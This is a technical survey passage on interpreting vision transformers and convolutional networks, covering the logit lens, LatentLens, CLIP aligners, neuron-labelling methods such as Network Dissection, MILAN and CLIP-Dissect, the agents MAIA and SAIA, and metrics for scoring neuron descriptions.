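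In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop a hair-colour classifier from relying on gender. They zeroed every layer-12 token whose description had nothing to do with hair, then retrained the classifier's linear layer. Accuracy on men without grey hair rose from 15.9 to 74.8 per cent. But the edit removed about 44 of the 49 patch tokens, and the researchers report no comparison with removing tokens at random, so part of the gain may come from discarding most of the image.

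### Visual tokens inside a language model

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, join a ViT to a language model. A learned connector turns the ViT's patch tokens into vectors that the language model accepts alongside words. Because the language model also processes text, it offers other ways to describe these visual tokens. The descriptions capture the language model's representation of the picture, after the ViT has processed it.

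A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its last vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary item a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector $h$ from an earlier layer and picks the item with the highest score,

$$\text{word}(h) = \arg\max_v\,(W_U h)_v.$$

The method assumes that the earlier vector is already in the same format as the output. This is a strong assumption for visual tokens, because the models were not trained to predict a word at those positions.

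Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried it on LLaVA 1.5, which splits an image into 576 patches with CLIP ViT-L/14. They took 170 photographs from COCO, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes, each with a large object, and counted how many of the object's patches decoded to its class name. In the best layer for each image, the average was 23.7 per cent. On Qwen2-VL-2B, with 253 images, it was 6.5 per cent. Choosing the best layer afterwards inflates these figures, while insisting on the class name lowers them. A patch of sweater that decodes to "diam", for its diamond pattern, counts as a failure. (Researchers have since applied the logit lens to point-cloud tokens too, a matter for the section on 3D language models.)

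Information about an object does seem to be located at the matching token positions. Neo and colleagues replaced the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, a mean of 33 tokens, with an average token. LLaVA 1.5 then stopped mentioning the object in 72 per cent of the descriptions that had named it. The figure was 2 per cent when they replaced 40 random tokens, and 49 per cent when they replaced the 40 that a gradient method ranked as most important. They chose the object's tokens by position, though, so the experiment doesn't test the decoded words.

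In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, as if they held a count. In a small check, ablating those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model's own processing produces the numbers.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the logit lens compares visual tokens with the wrong thing. A vector from the middle of a language model should resemble other vectors from the middle, where words have already absorbed their context. Their method works as follows:

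1. Run about three million short captions from the Visual Genome dataset through the language model, and store vectors for individual words in context at eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary item and layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between a visual token and every stored vector, whichever layer it comes from.
3. Return the closest words together with their captions.

For example, a patch of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". When a patch shows the printed word "couch", LatentLens returns "couch", while the logit lens returns "potato", a likely next word. Visual tokens entering the language model tend to match stored vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, which helps explain why comparisons with input or output word vectors miss so much.

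To count interpretable tokens, the researchers showed GPT-5 the picture with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, plus the five words closest to the token. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, an idea associated with it, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's judgements matched the researchers' annotations in 84.4 per cent of 1,020 cases. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, 68 per cent of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 24 per cent with the logit lens, and 32 per cent with a method that compares tokens with the language model's input word vectors. The LatentLens average was 86 per cent for Molmo-7B-D but only 33 to 35 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

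One word in five is a lenient standard, and some of the researchers' controls suggest how lenient. They retrained the connector between CLIP ViT-L/14 and the language model OLMo-7B in several ways.

| Connector | Tokens judged interpretable, per cent | Top-five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on captions | 72.3 | |
| Different random seed | 72.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear map instead of an MLP | 72.1 | 2.1 |
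| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Stopped after 100 of 12,000 steps | 11.7 | not measured |

The connector trained to answer "top" or "bottom" still scored 38 per cent, through a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Training with a new seed changed about half of the closest words, so the exact word attached to a token depends partly on the connector's training run. The score did not change, however, and Krojer and colleagues describe the replacements as highly similar in meaning.

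The vision encoder DINOv2 was trained without text, yet its tokens were about as interpretable as CLIP's after a connector was trained on captions. Captions generated with DINOv2 were worse, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for models using CLIP or a similar encoder. So a model can have a high share of interpretable tokens and still lose much of the image's content. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the interpretations affect the model's output.

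### A linear map into CLIP's space

A ViT without a language model attached needs an aligner. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, run the same images $x$ through the model to be explained, $f_s$, and through CLIP's image encoder, $f_t$. They then fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict one vector from the other:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert W^{\top} f_s(x) + b - f_t(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

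The fit needs no captions or labels. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet's training images and CLIP ViT-B/16. To look for "red food", they put the phrase into several templates such as "a photo of", encoded each result with CLIP's text encoder, averaged the encodings and compared the average with the aligned image vectors. For a convolutional network trained with DINO, the ImageNet classes closest to "in a tree" were ones that often appear in trees.

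The aligner is a linear map because a more flexible one could change the content of the vectors. The assumption is that both models store much the same information, in forms that a linear map can relate. The evidence for this is fairly good. Models with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, could classify images from text after alignment. In a few cases, particularly colour recognition, they did better than the larger CLIP model whose vectors the aligner was trained to predict, and that advantage is unlikely to have come from CLIP.

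*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to explain individual predictions in sentences. But describing an attention head requires the parts that add up to the final vector, and a single map fitted to that vector has not been fitted to those parts.

### One map for each component

Sriram Balasubramanian, Samyadeep Basu and Soheil Feizi give each component its own map in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They first split the final vector $z$ into contributions $c_i$ from heads and MLPs. The formula for a plain ViT does not fit designs that merge patches or limit attention to windows, so their program traces the recorded computation backwards. A linear step can be applied to each term of a sum separately, so the program keeps splitting until it reaches a non-linear step. It counts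 only direct contributions, as TextSpan does.

Each contribution then gets a linear map $f_i$, trained so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. Many sets of maps could achieve this, and some would lead to wrong descriptions of the components. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 along a direction for shape and by 1 along one for texture. A map that multiplies the texture direction by 5 changes these to 3 and 5, so TextSpan would label the head "texture".

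To prevent this, the researchers require that a longer vector never ends up shorter than a vector it exceeded before, whether the two pass through the same map or different ones. They prove that every map must then be a rotation or reflection multiplied by one common scale, so that $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$. The training loss encourages this property with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\rVert_F.$$

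Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the resulting words on DeiT-B/16, a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, because its classification layer contains a vector for each of the 1,000 classes in the model's own space. They used TextSpan to choose ten class names for each component twice, first with those vectors and without CLIP, then after mapping the component into CLIP's space. With the full method, 18.5 per cent of the names in the two lists matched exactly, compared with 15.5 per cent without the penalty and 8 per cent with a single shared map. Ten names drawn at random would give about 1 per cent. The aligned descriptions therefore contain information about the components, but more than four in five names differ, and counting near-synonyms as matches would recover only some of them.

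The researchers also found that most components have no single role. Many heads in models trained on ImageNet encode the same property, and a single component in the larger models often responds only weakly on its own. They therefore score how much each component matters to a property such as "pattern". They encode examples of the property ("spotted", "striped", "chequered" and so on) and turn the text vectors into perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$. For component $i$ and property $p$, the score is

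$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}_x\left(b_j^{\top} f_i(c_i),\; b_j^{\top}\sum_m f_m(c_m)\right),$$

where the correlation runs over images $x$. A component scores highly if it rises and falls with the whole representation along those directions.

This ranking of components agreed fairly well with one based on CLIP's own image-text similarities, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 on five models. Both rankings use the same aligned vectors, so they could agree even if the aligner were faulty. Searching for similar images is a more independent test, because it uses the aligner only to choose the components, then compares vectors in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. These are selected examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components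 for each image.

They also repeated the Waterbirds experiment, replacing the ten components most associated with "location" but not with "bird" by their averages.

| Accuracy on the worst group, per cent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7 | 74.4 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Swin | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Every model improved, but the results do not include a comparison with removing ten random components. In the original experiment on CLIP ViT-L/14, a lucky random removal also raised accuracy, so the smaller gains here could be due to chance.

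### Words that come from the aligner

The main objection to these methods is that the words may come from the aligner or from CLIP and reveal little about the model being explained. A linear map cannot add information about an image that the source vector lacks, but it can attach the name of one thing to something else that usually appears with it.

Suppose a small model records only whether a picture shows a fish (1) or a bird (0), while CLIP also records water. If 90 per cent of the fish pictures and 10 per cent of the bird pictures contain water, the best linear prediction of CLIP's "water" value is 0.1 + 0.8 × fish. A picture of a fish on a kitchen table gets 0.9 for water. The description "water" would fit most of the training images, although the small model's only information about water is whether the picture shows a fish or a bird.

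One control is to train the aligner on shuffled pairs, matching each image's vector with CLIP's vector for a different image. The map should then learn to output roughly the average CLIP vector, and any description that still scores well reflects ImageNet more than the model. A second control is to align an untrained ViT. Its vectors probably still carry some colour and layout, so the test would show how many sensible words an aligner can produce from a model that has learned no concepts. None of the experiments described above uses either control. The closest is the barely trained connector in *LatentLens*, where only 12 per cent of tokens were interpretable, but both the vision encoder and the language model were fully trained.

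Held-out concepts would test the fish problem more directly. Researchers could train the aligner without pictures of water, or test it on fish out of water and water without fish. Moayeri and colleagues did this only partly. They had ImageNet models sort images into broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, that the models had never learned as labels, and the models did well. But the aligner's training data already included such animals, along with CLIP's vectors for them. In another test, which used no attribute labels for training, the aligned vectors predicted attributes of objects in the RIVAL10 dataset with an AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

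Ablation tests whether the named part affects the output. Chen and colleagues ran the most complete version among these methods, choosing tokens by their descriptions and comparing them with random ones, but they worked inside CLIP and needed no aligner. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, combine ablation with aligners. They learn maps to CLIP and back, erase sets of concepts from an image's vector, and look for the smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction or whose presence is enough to preserve it. For some ship images, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction. They tested CLIP and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG19.

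Such an erasure shows that the classifier depends on a direction, but the direction's name can still be wrong. In the fish example, the source model's only direction that could match "water" is the one for fish, so erasing "water" would change the prediction and seem to confirm the wrong word. To catch the mistake, researchers would also need pictures in which fish and water appear separately.

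## Naming single neurons from the images that activate them

Aligners can attach the wrong word to a vector, but researchers can name a neuron without one by using the images that activate it. They run a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. They select the images or regions with the strongest activations and look for words that describe what these have in common. Most results come from convolutional networks, where a "neuron" is a filter with one activation for each position in the image. An MLP neuron in a ViT has one activation per token, which gives a similar but coarser map.

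### Matching activations with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming with labelled data. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For neuron $k$, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. It then computes the intersection over union, counted in pixels, of this region and $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled as concept $c$:

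$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, as long as that score exceeds 0.04. Two 100-pixel regions that share only 8 pixels would pass. The threshold has to be low because the neuron's region is so small. A concept that covers a tenth of the dataset could score at most about 0.05, even if it contained the neuron's whole region. Yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of neurons pass the threshold, even in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable.

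Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to recognise scenes, then asked people to judge the names given to its neurons. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 per cent of the human-written names in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them by rotating the space of activations. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. The network would classify exactly as before if it then undid the rotation, so the drop reflects only how well the units match concepts. Individual neurons in this layer are therefore easier to name than arbitrary directions. The same may hold for MLP neurons in a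 ViT, since each also passes through its own non-linear function, but the experiment did not include any.

### From fixed labels to free text

Network Dissection can only use names from Broden. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit by training a model to write descriptions. The system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and highlights the active regions. For training data, the researchers showed people these sets of images for about 20,000 neurons in seven networks and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. Three people described each set.

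The most probable caption is often a vague one that would suit many neurons. MILAN therefore chooses the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

where $E$ is the set of regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose "colourful objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and also 0.10 overall, while "splashes of water" has 0.08 for these regions and 0.001 overall. The scores are −1.84 and −1.14, so MILAN picks the splashes, although the other caption is more probable.

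As *CoSy* (2024) notes, MILAN's reliance on this collection of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, let CLIP do the matching, so the method needs only unlabelled images and a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words:

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between every image and every word, and turn each image's similarities into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ over the word list.
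2. Record the neuron's average activation on each image.
3. Give each image a probability $w_k(x)$ of being a true example of whatever neuron $k$ detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others.
4. Choose the word $t$ with the highest score.

The score, called SoftWPMI, is

$$\log L_k(t) - \lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} L_j(t)\Big), \qquad L_k(t) = \prod_x \big[1 - w_k(x)\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\big],$$

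where $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer and $\lambda$ is 1. $L_k(t)$ is high if the word suits all the likely examples. The second term penalises words that suit the other neurons' examples too, much as MILAN does.

### A neuron, five images and three words

Suppose the probe dataset has five images and the word list has three entries. The values of $w$ are lower than real ones so that their effect is visible.

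| Image | Activation | $w$ | "dog" | "lawn" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Football pitch | 7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Picnic | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dog on a sofa | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| City street | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For "dog", the first image contributes a factor of 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46, the second 0.28 and the third 0.60. The last two images have $w = 0$, so each contributes a factor of 1. The product is 0.08 for "dog", 0.13 for "lawn" and 0.16 for "outdoors", so "outdoors" has the highest product at this stage.

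Suppose that the average product over all neurons in the layer is 0.05 for "dog", 0.05 for "lawn" and 0.15 for "outdoors". With the second term included, the scores are 0.44, 0.99 and 0.04, so the neuron is named "lawn". The dog on the sofa is good evidence against "dog", but it doesn't affect the result because the neuron barely responds to it.

### How the labels compare

Hidden neurons have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer, where each neuron stands for a class with a known name. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect named 95 per cent of these neurons correctly. With plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP scores in place of SoftWPMI, it named only 16 per cent correctly. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, CLIP-Dissect got 58 per cent right and Network Dissection 44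 per cent, using the same images and vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

However, these neurons are the easiest to name, because training pushed each one towards a single named class. For hidden neurons in the same two networks, online raters looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly and rated CLIP-Dissect's names 3.57 out of 5 on average. Names drawn at random from the word list averaged 2.61, so the raters were generous, and the method's advantage over random naming is about one point.

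Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human-written ones using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. For neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet152 that MILAN had not seen in training, MILAN scored 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.27 for MILAN without the penalty on common phrases. The researchers call this a sanity check and do not offer it as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable. *DeViL* (2023), which presents another method for describing visual features, reports average scores of 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, an image captioning method. The penalty may therefore matter less with a stronger captioner.

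MILAN's descriptions also helped to find neurons that influence the output. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in a corner of half of the pictures, and tested it on pictures with random names. MILAN described 300 of 1,024 neurons as responding to text. The researchers removed these neurons in order, starting with those least important on ordinary images. Removing 13 raised accuracy by 4.9 points from 58.8 per cent, while applying the same procedure to all neurons raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the test pictures to decide when to stop; when they did not, the gain was 3.1 points.

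### What the strongest images leave out

All three methods name a neuron from a small part of its behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng checked how well the names fit images that produced weaker activations, using some of the most interpretable neurons in their two ResNets. The names fit the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but images sampled from the top 1 or 5 per cent often showed quite different things. Colour names lost less accuracy than object names. Part of the decline comes from the probe dataset, which may contain only a few dozen pictures of a given object. Judging a name by the most activating images also favours broad words. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that "animal" is true of every image that activates a neuron for pets.

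The choice of probe dataset can change the names a lot. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ImageNet's images with the small pictures of CIFAR-100, CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on ResNet-50's final layer fell from 95 to 46 per cent. It still identified 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons, although the researchers say CIFAR-100 contains no dogs. It also correctly named a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful when it works, but it means a name can refer to something that appears in none of the images used to choose it.

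Things that often appear together also cause naming errors. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect named one neuron "underwater" that probably detects blue, and another "zebra" that probably detects stripes. It also missed a neuron for white backgrounds. The method averages a neuron's activation over the image and compares the result with CLIP's encoding of the whole image, so it discards where the neuron was active. MILAN receives the active regions but sometimes describes their surroundings. It described a neuron in layer 8 of the ViT DINO as "athletes", where people wrote "the crowd".

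A larger word list makes CLIP-Dissect's names more accurate. On ResNet-50's final layer, increasing the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words raised the average similarity between its names and the true class names from 0.42 to 0.53. But some neurons have no simple function, so no list can give them a simple name. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that these make up 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons in their two networks.

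### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for all three methods. Hernandez and colleagues show one that is active for dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description omits the cupcakes. Network Dissection can find that a neuron passes the threshold for several concepts, but it keeps only the highest-scoring one.

CLIP-Dissect has a different problem with such neurons, because it scores a word by multiplying how well it fits each image. If half of a neuron's strongest images show trains and half show dogs, "train" and "dog" each fit only half of the images, so a vague word that fits every image a little can outscore both. Oikarinen and Weng also tried pairs of words, built from the 100 best single words for each neuron. They found the first results promising, but the search was slow and inconsistent.

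Neurons with mixed descriptions may matter less to the network. Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons from a ResNet18, starting with those whose MILAN descriptions contained the most dissimilar words. ImageNet accuracy fell much less than when they removed neurons at random. But they relied on MILAN's descriptions to decide which neurons were mixed, so a neuron like the one for dogs and cupcakes could count as a plain dog neuron if its description included only dogs.

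### Agents that run experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent that uses OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V to test what a neuron responds to. MAIA writes short programs that call a set of tools, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. It usually forms a hypothesis from the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. It can then test the hypothesis by generating pictures from text or editing existing ones and measuring the neuron's response to each. For a neuron that seems to detect bow ties, MAIA might compare the responses to a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. It can also have the images described by a second copy of GPT-4V that has not been given the earlier experiments. This is meant to keep MAIA's hypothesis from biasing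 the descriptions.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks: a ResNet-152, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and DINO. For a quarter of these neurons, human experts using the same tools also wrote descriptions. A language model turned the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts into a shared pool of 42 image prompts per neuron. For each description, another copy of the model picked the seven prompts most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron. In all three networks, the pictures chosen for MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more than those chosen for MILAN's, and often about as much as those chosen for the experts'.

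The shared pool can reveal that a label is incomplete. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but is labeled only "trains", the language model may choose a picture of a dog as one that should not activate the neuron, but the neuron will respond to it. This works only if another method's description has added dogs to the pool.

The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector, so that the correct descriptions were known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was also present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 per cent of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53 per cent. These neurons cover only simple concepts the detector can recognise, so real neurons are probably harder to describe.

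MAIA also helped to improve a ResNet-18 classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by the image backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons in the final layer and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed itself. A new classifier using these neurons correctly classified 83.7 per cent of test images with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical method gave 75.7 per cent, and choosing them at random gave about 70.5 per cent. This suggests that MAIA's experiments found something that the training data alone did not show.

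MAIA is limited by its image tools, which sometimes fail to produce or edit a picture as instructed. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that it did better with a stronger image generator. MAIA also draws conclusions from small samples and can favour its first hypothesis, so the researchers still recommend human supervision.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check to catch such errors. Once their agent, SAIA, reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes prompts for pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA reconsiders and runs more experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds. On 130 models with deliberately built-in biases, its answers improved with each round of reflection. However, SAIA explains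 a model's output score, not its hidden neurons. For example, it concluded that CLIP's ViT recognises teachers by the classroom behind them.

### What researchers use for ViT neurons now

The older methods have been tried on few ViT neurons.

| Method | Networks with measured results | Evidence on ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet | none in the original work |
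| MILAN | AlexNet, ResNet152, BigGAN, DINO | BERTScore of 0.34 on DINO after training on convolutional networks only |
| CLIP-Dissect | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | selected examples from ViT-B/16, without scores |
| MAIA | ResNet-152, CLIP ResNet-50, DINO | 100 MLP neurons in DINO |

MILAN's score on DINO is close to its scores on unfamiliar convolutional networks, so its captions seem to transfer to both about equally well. Oikarinen and Weng show the most interpretable ViT-B/16 neurons from the end of the network. Many of these neurons respond to places such as kitchens and highways, although the network learned to classify objects.

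Since 2025, general vision-language models have increasingly written the descriptions. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o describes a neuron from its activations on image and text tokens, and a simulator checks how reliable the descriptions of visual neurons are. Researchers also still label neurons in convolutional networks, as in *LINE*.

*AnyBottle* (2026) labels features of a sparse autoencoder or of a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose final layer receives only scores for named concepts, instead of neurons. It uses a version of MAIA that runs on local vision-language models, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per unit. The agent still examines the images that activate a unit most strongly and generates or edits others. Researchers hope that such features have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, which would make a short label more likely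 to be complete.

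## Scoring how well a description fits a unit

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA can give three different labels to the same neuron. They were also evaluated in different ways, from similarity to human-written descriptions to responses to generated pictures, so comparing their labels requires a common measure of fit. Nearly all measures compare the same two lists of numbers, but they can rank the same labels in opposite orders.

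### Two vectors and a score

Suppose researchers run $n$ probe images through a network. The vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on each image. The vector $c$ records whether each image shows the described concept, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. A measure of fit turns $a$ and $c$ into one number.

Several measures first reduce both vectors to yes or no, for instance by counting only the highest 0.5 per cent of activations as active. With $|a|$ for the number of active images, $|c|$ for the number that show the concept and $a\cdot c$ for the number that do both,

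$$\text{recall}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|c|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|+|c|-a\cdot c}.$$

Recall is the share of active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of concept images that activate the unit. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept. The F1 score, $2(a\cdot c)/(|a|+|c|)$, always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union (IoU).

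AUC compares every active image with every inactive one. With $A$ for the active images and $I$ for the inactive ones,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A|\,|I|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in I}\left(\mathbb{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i=c_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of $a$ and $c$, and so measures how often an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. Correlation needs no threshold:

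$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

with $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each vector.

Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes 10 pictures of dogs, five of them poodles, and 90 of other animals. A unit is equally active on all 10 dog pictures and inactive on every other image.

| Label | Images showing it | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Inverse AUC | Correlation |
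|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| poodle | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.71 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall and an AUC of 0.95, although the unit is inactive for nine in ten animal pictures. Precision and inverse AUC have the opposite weakness and hardly penalise "poodle". Adding 9,000 pictures of furniture would raise the AUC of "animal" above 0.99, while its IoU would stay at 0.10 and its correlation would barely change.

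### Damaging a correct label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, puts the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this common form. They differ in the score, the source of $c$, the probe images, and whether they compare whole images, tokens or pixels. The probe images should not be the ones that produced the label. Many familiar evaluations amount to simple scores. When raters judge whether a name suits a neuron's most active images, as they did for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, the result is roughly recall. MAIA's test with generated pictures is close to a mean activation difference, which is the unit's average activation with the concept minus its average without it.

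The researchers then damaged correct labels in two ways and checked whether the score fell. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s in $c$ to 0s, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both real units and idealised ones that match a concept perfectly. The percentages below are for the real units.

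| Measure | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with twice the labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | no |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | no |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | yes |

F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) also passed. However, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can make cosine similarity unreliable. On ViT-B/16, replacing the random changes with real broader and narrower classes gave much the same results.

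Most of the failures come from rare concepts. When a concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, nearly every measure except recall can detect the extra labels, but a single ImageNet class covers only 0.1 per cent of images. The problem is worse for sparse autoencoder features, which are trained to activate rarely.

The real units included the final layer of a ViT-B/16 and linear probes on CLIP ViT-B/32, but the hidden neurons came only from ResNets. For these neurons, the researchers took the label with the highest IoU as the correct one, which gives IoU an advantage. The idealised units show the same failures whatever the network, so the measures that failed would probably also fail on hidden ViT neurons. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because they detect only two kinds of error.

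The way researchers sample images can also make a good measure unreliable. To reduce labelling, they often take half of the sample from the unit's most active inputs and half from random ones. Correlation fails the extra labels test on such samples. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this sampling method only with correlation measures, but F1 has the same problem in the dog example. If the sample contains the 10 dogs and 10 random inactive images, about one of the random images shows another animal, and "animal" gets an F1 of about 0.96, compared with 0.18 on all 1,000 images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) checks its feature descriptions with F1 on held-out active samples and random negatives, as a lightweight proxy, so its scores may be too high for broad descriptions.

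### Units with known answers

Units whose function is known allow a more direct comparison of the measures. Oikarinen and colleagues used each measure to score every pairing of unit and description, then rated the measure on how reliably it scored correct pairings above incorrect ones. Guessing would get a rating of about 0, and perfect separation a rating of 1. Averaged over ten combinations of model and labels, the ratings were 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.81 for IoU, 0.77 for AUC and 0.67 for recall.

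These results depend heavily on which wrong labels are available. For the 1,000 class neurons of ViT-B/16, with ImageNet's own labels as $c$, recall scored 0.999. Adding 400 units for broader classes, along with their names, lowered recall's score to 0.08, while correlation still reached 0.94. An evaluation with only unrelated wrong labels can therefore make a poor measure look excellent.

The source of $c$ also matters. When SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, predicted which images showed each concept, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 on the same 1,400 units. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP in this way to simulate a neuron's activations from its description. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses one language model both to write descriptions from captions of image patches and to simulate the activations. A simulator's mistakes can lower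 the score of a correct description, and could raise the score of a wrong one if the labeller makes the same mistakes.

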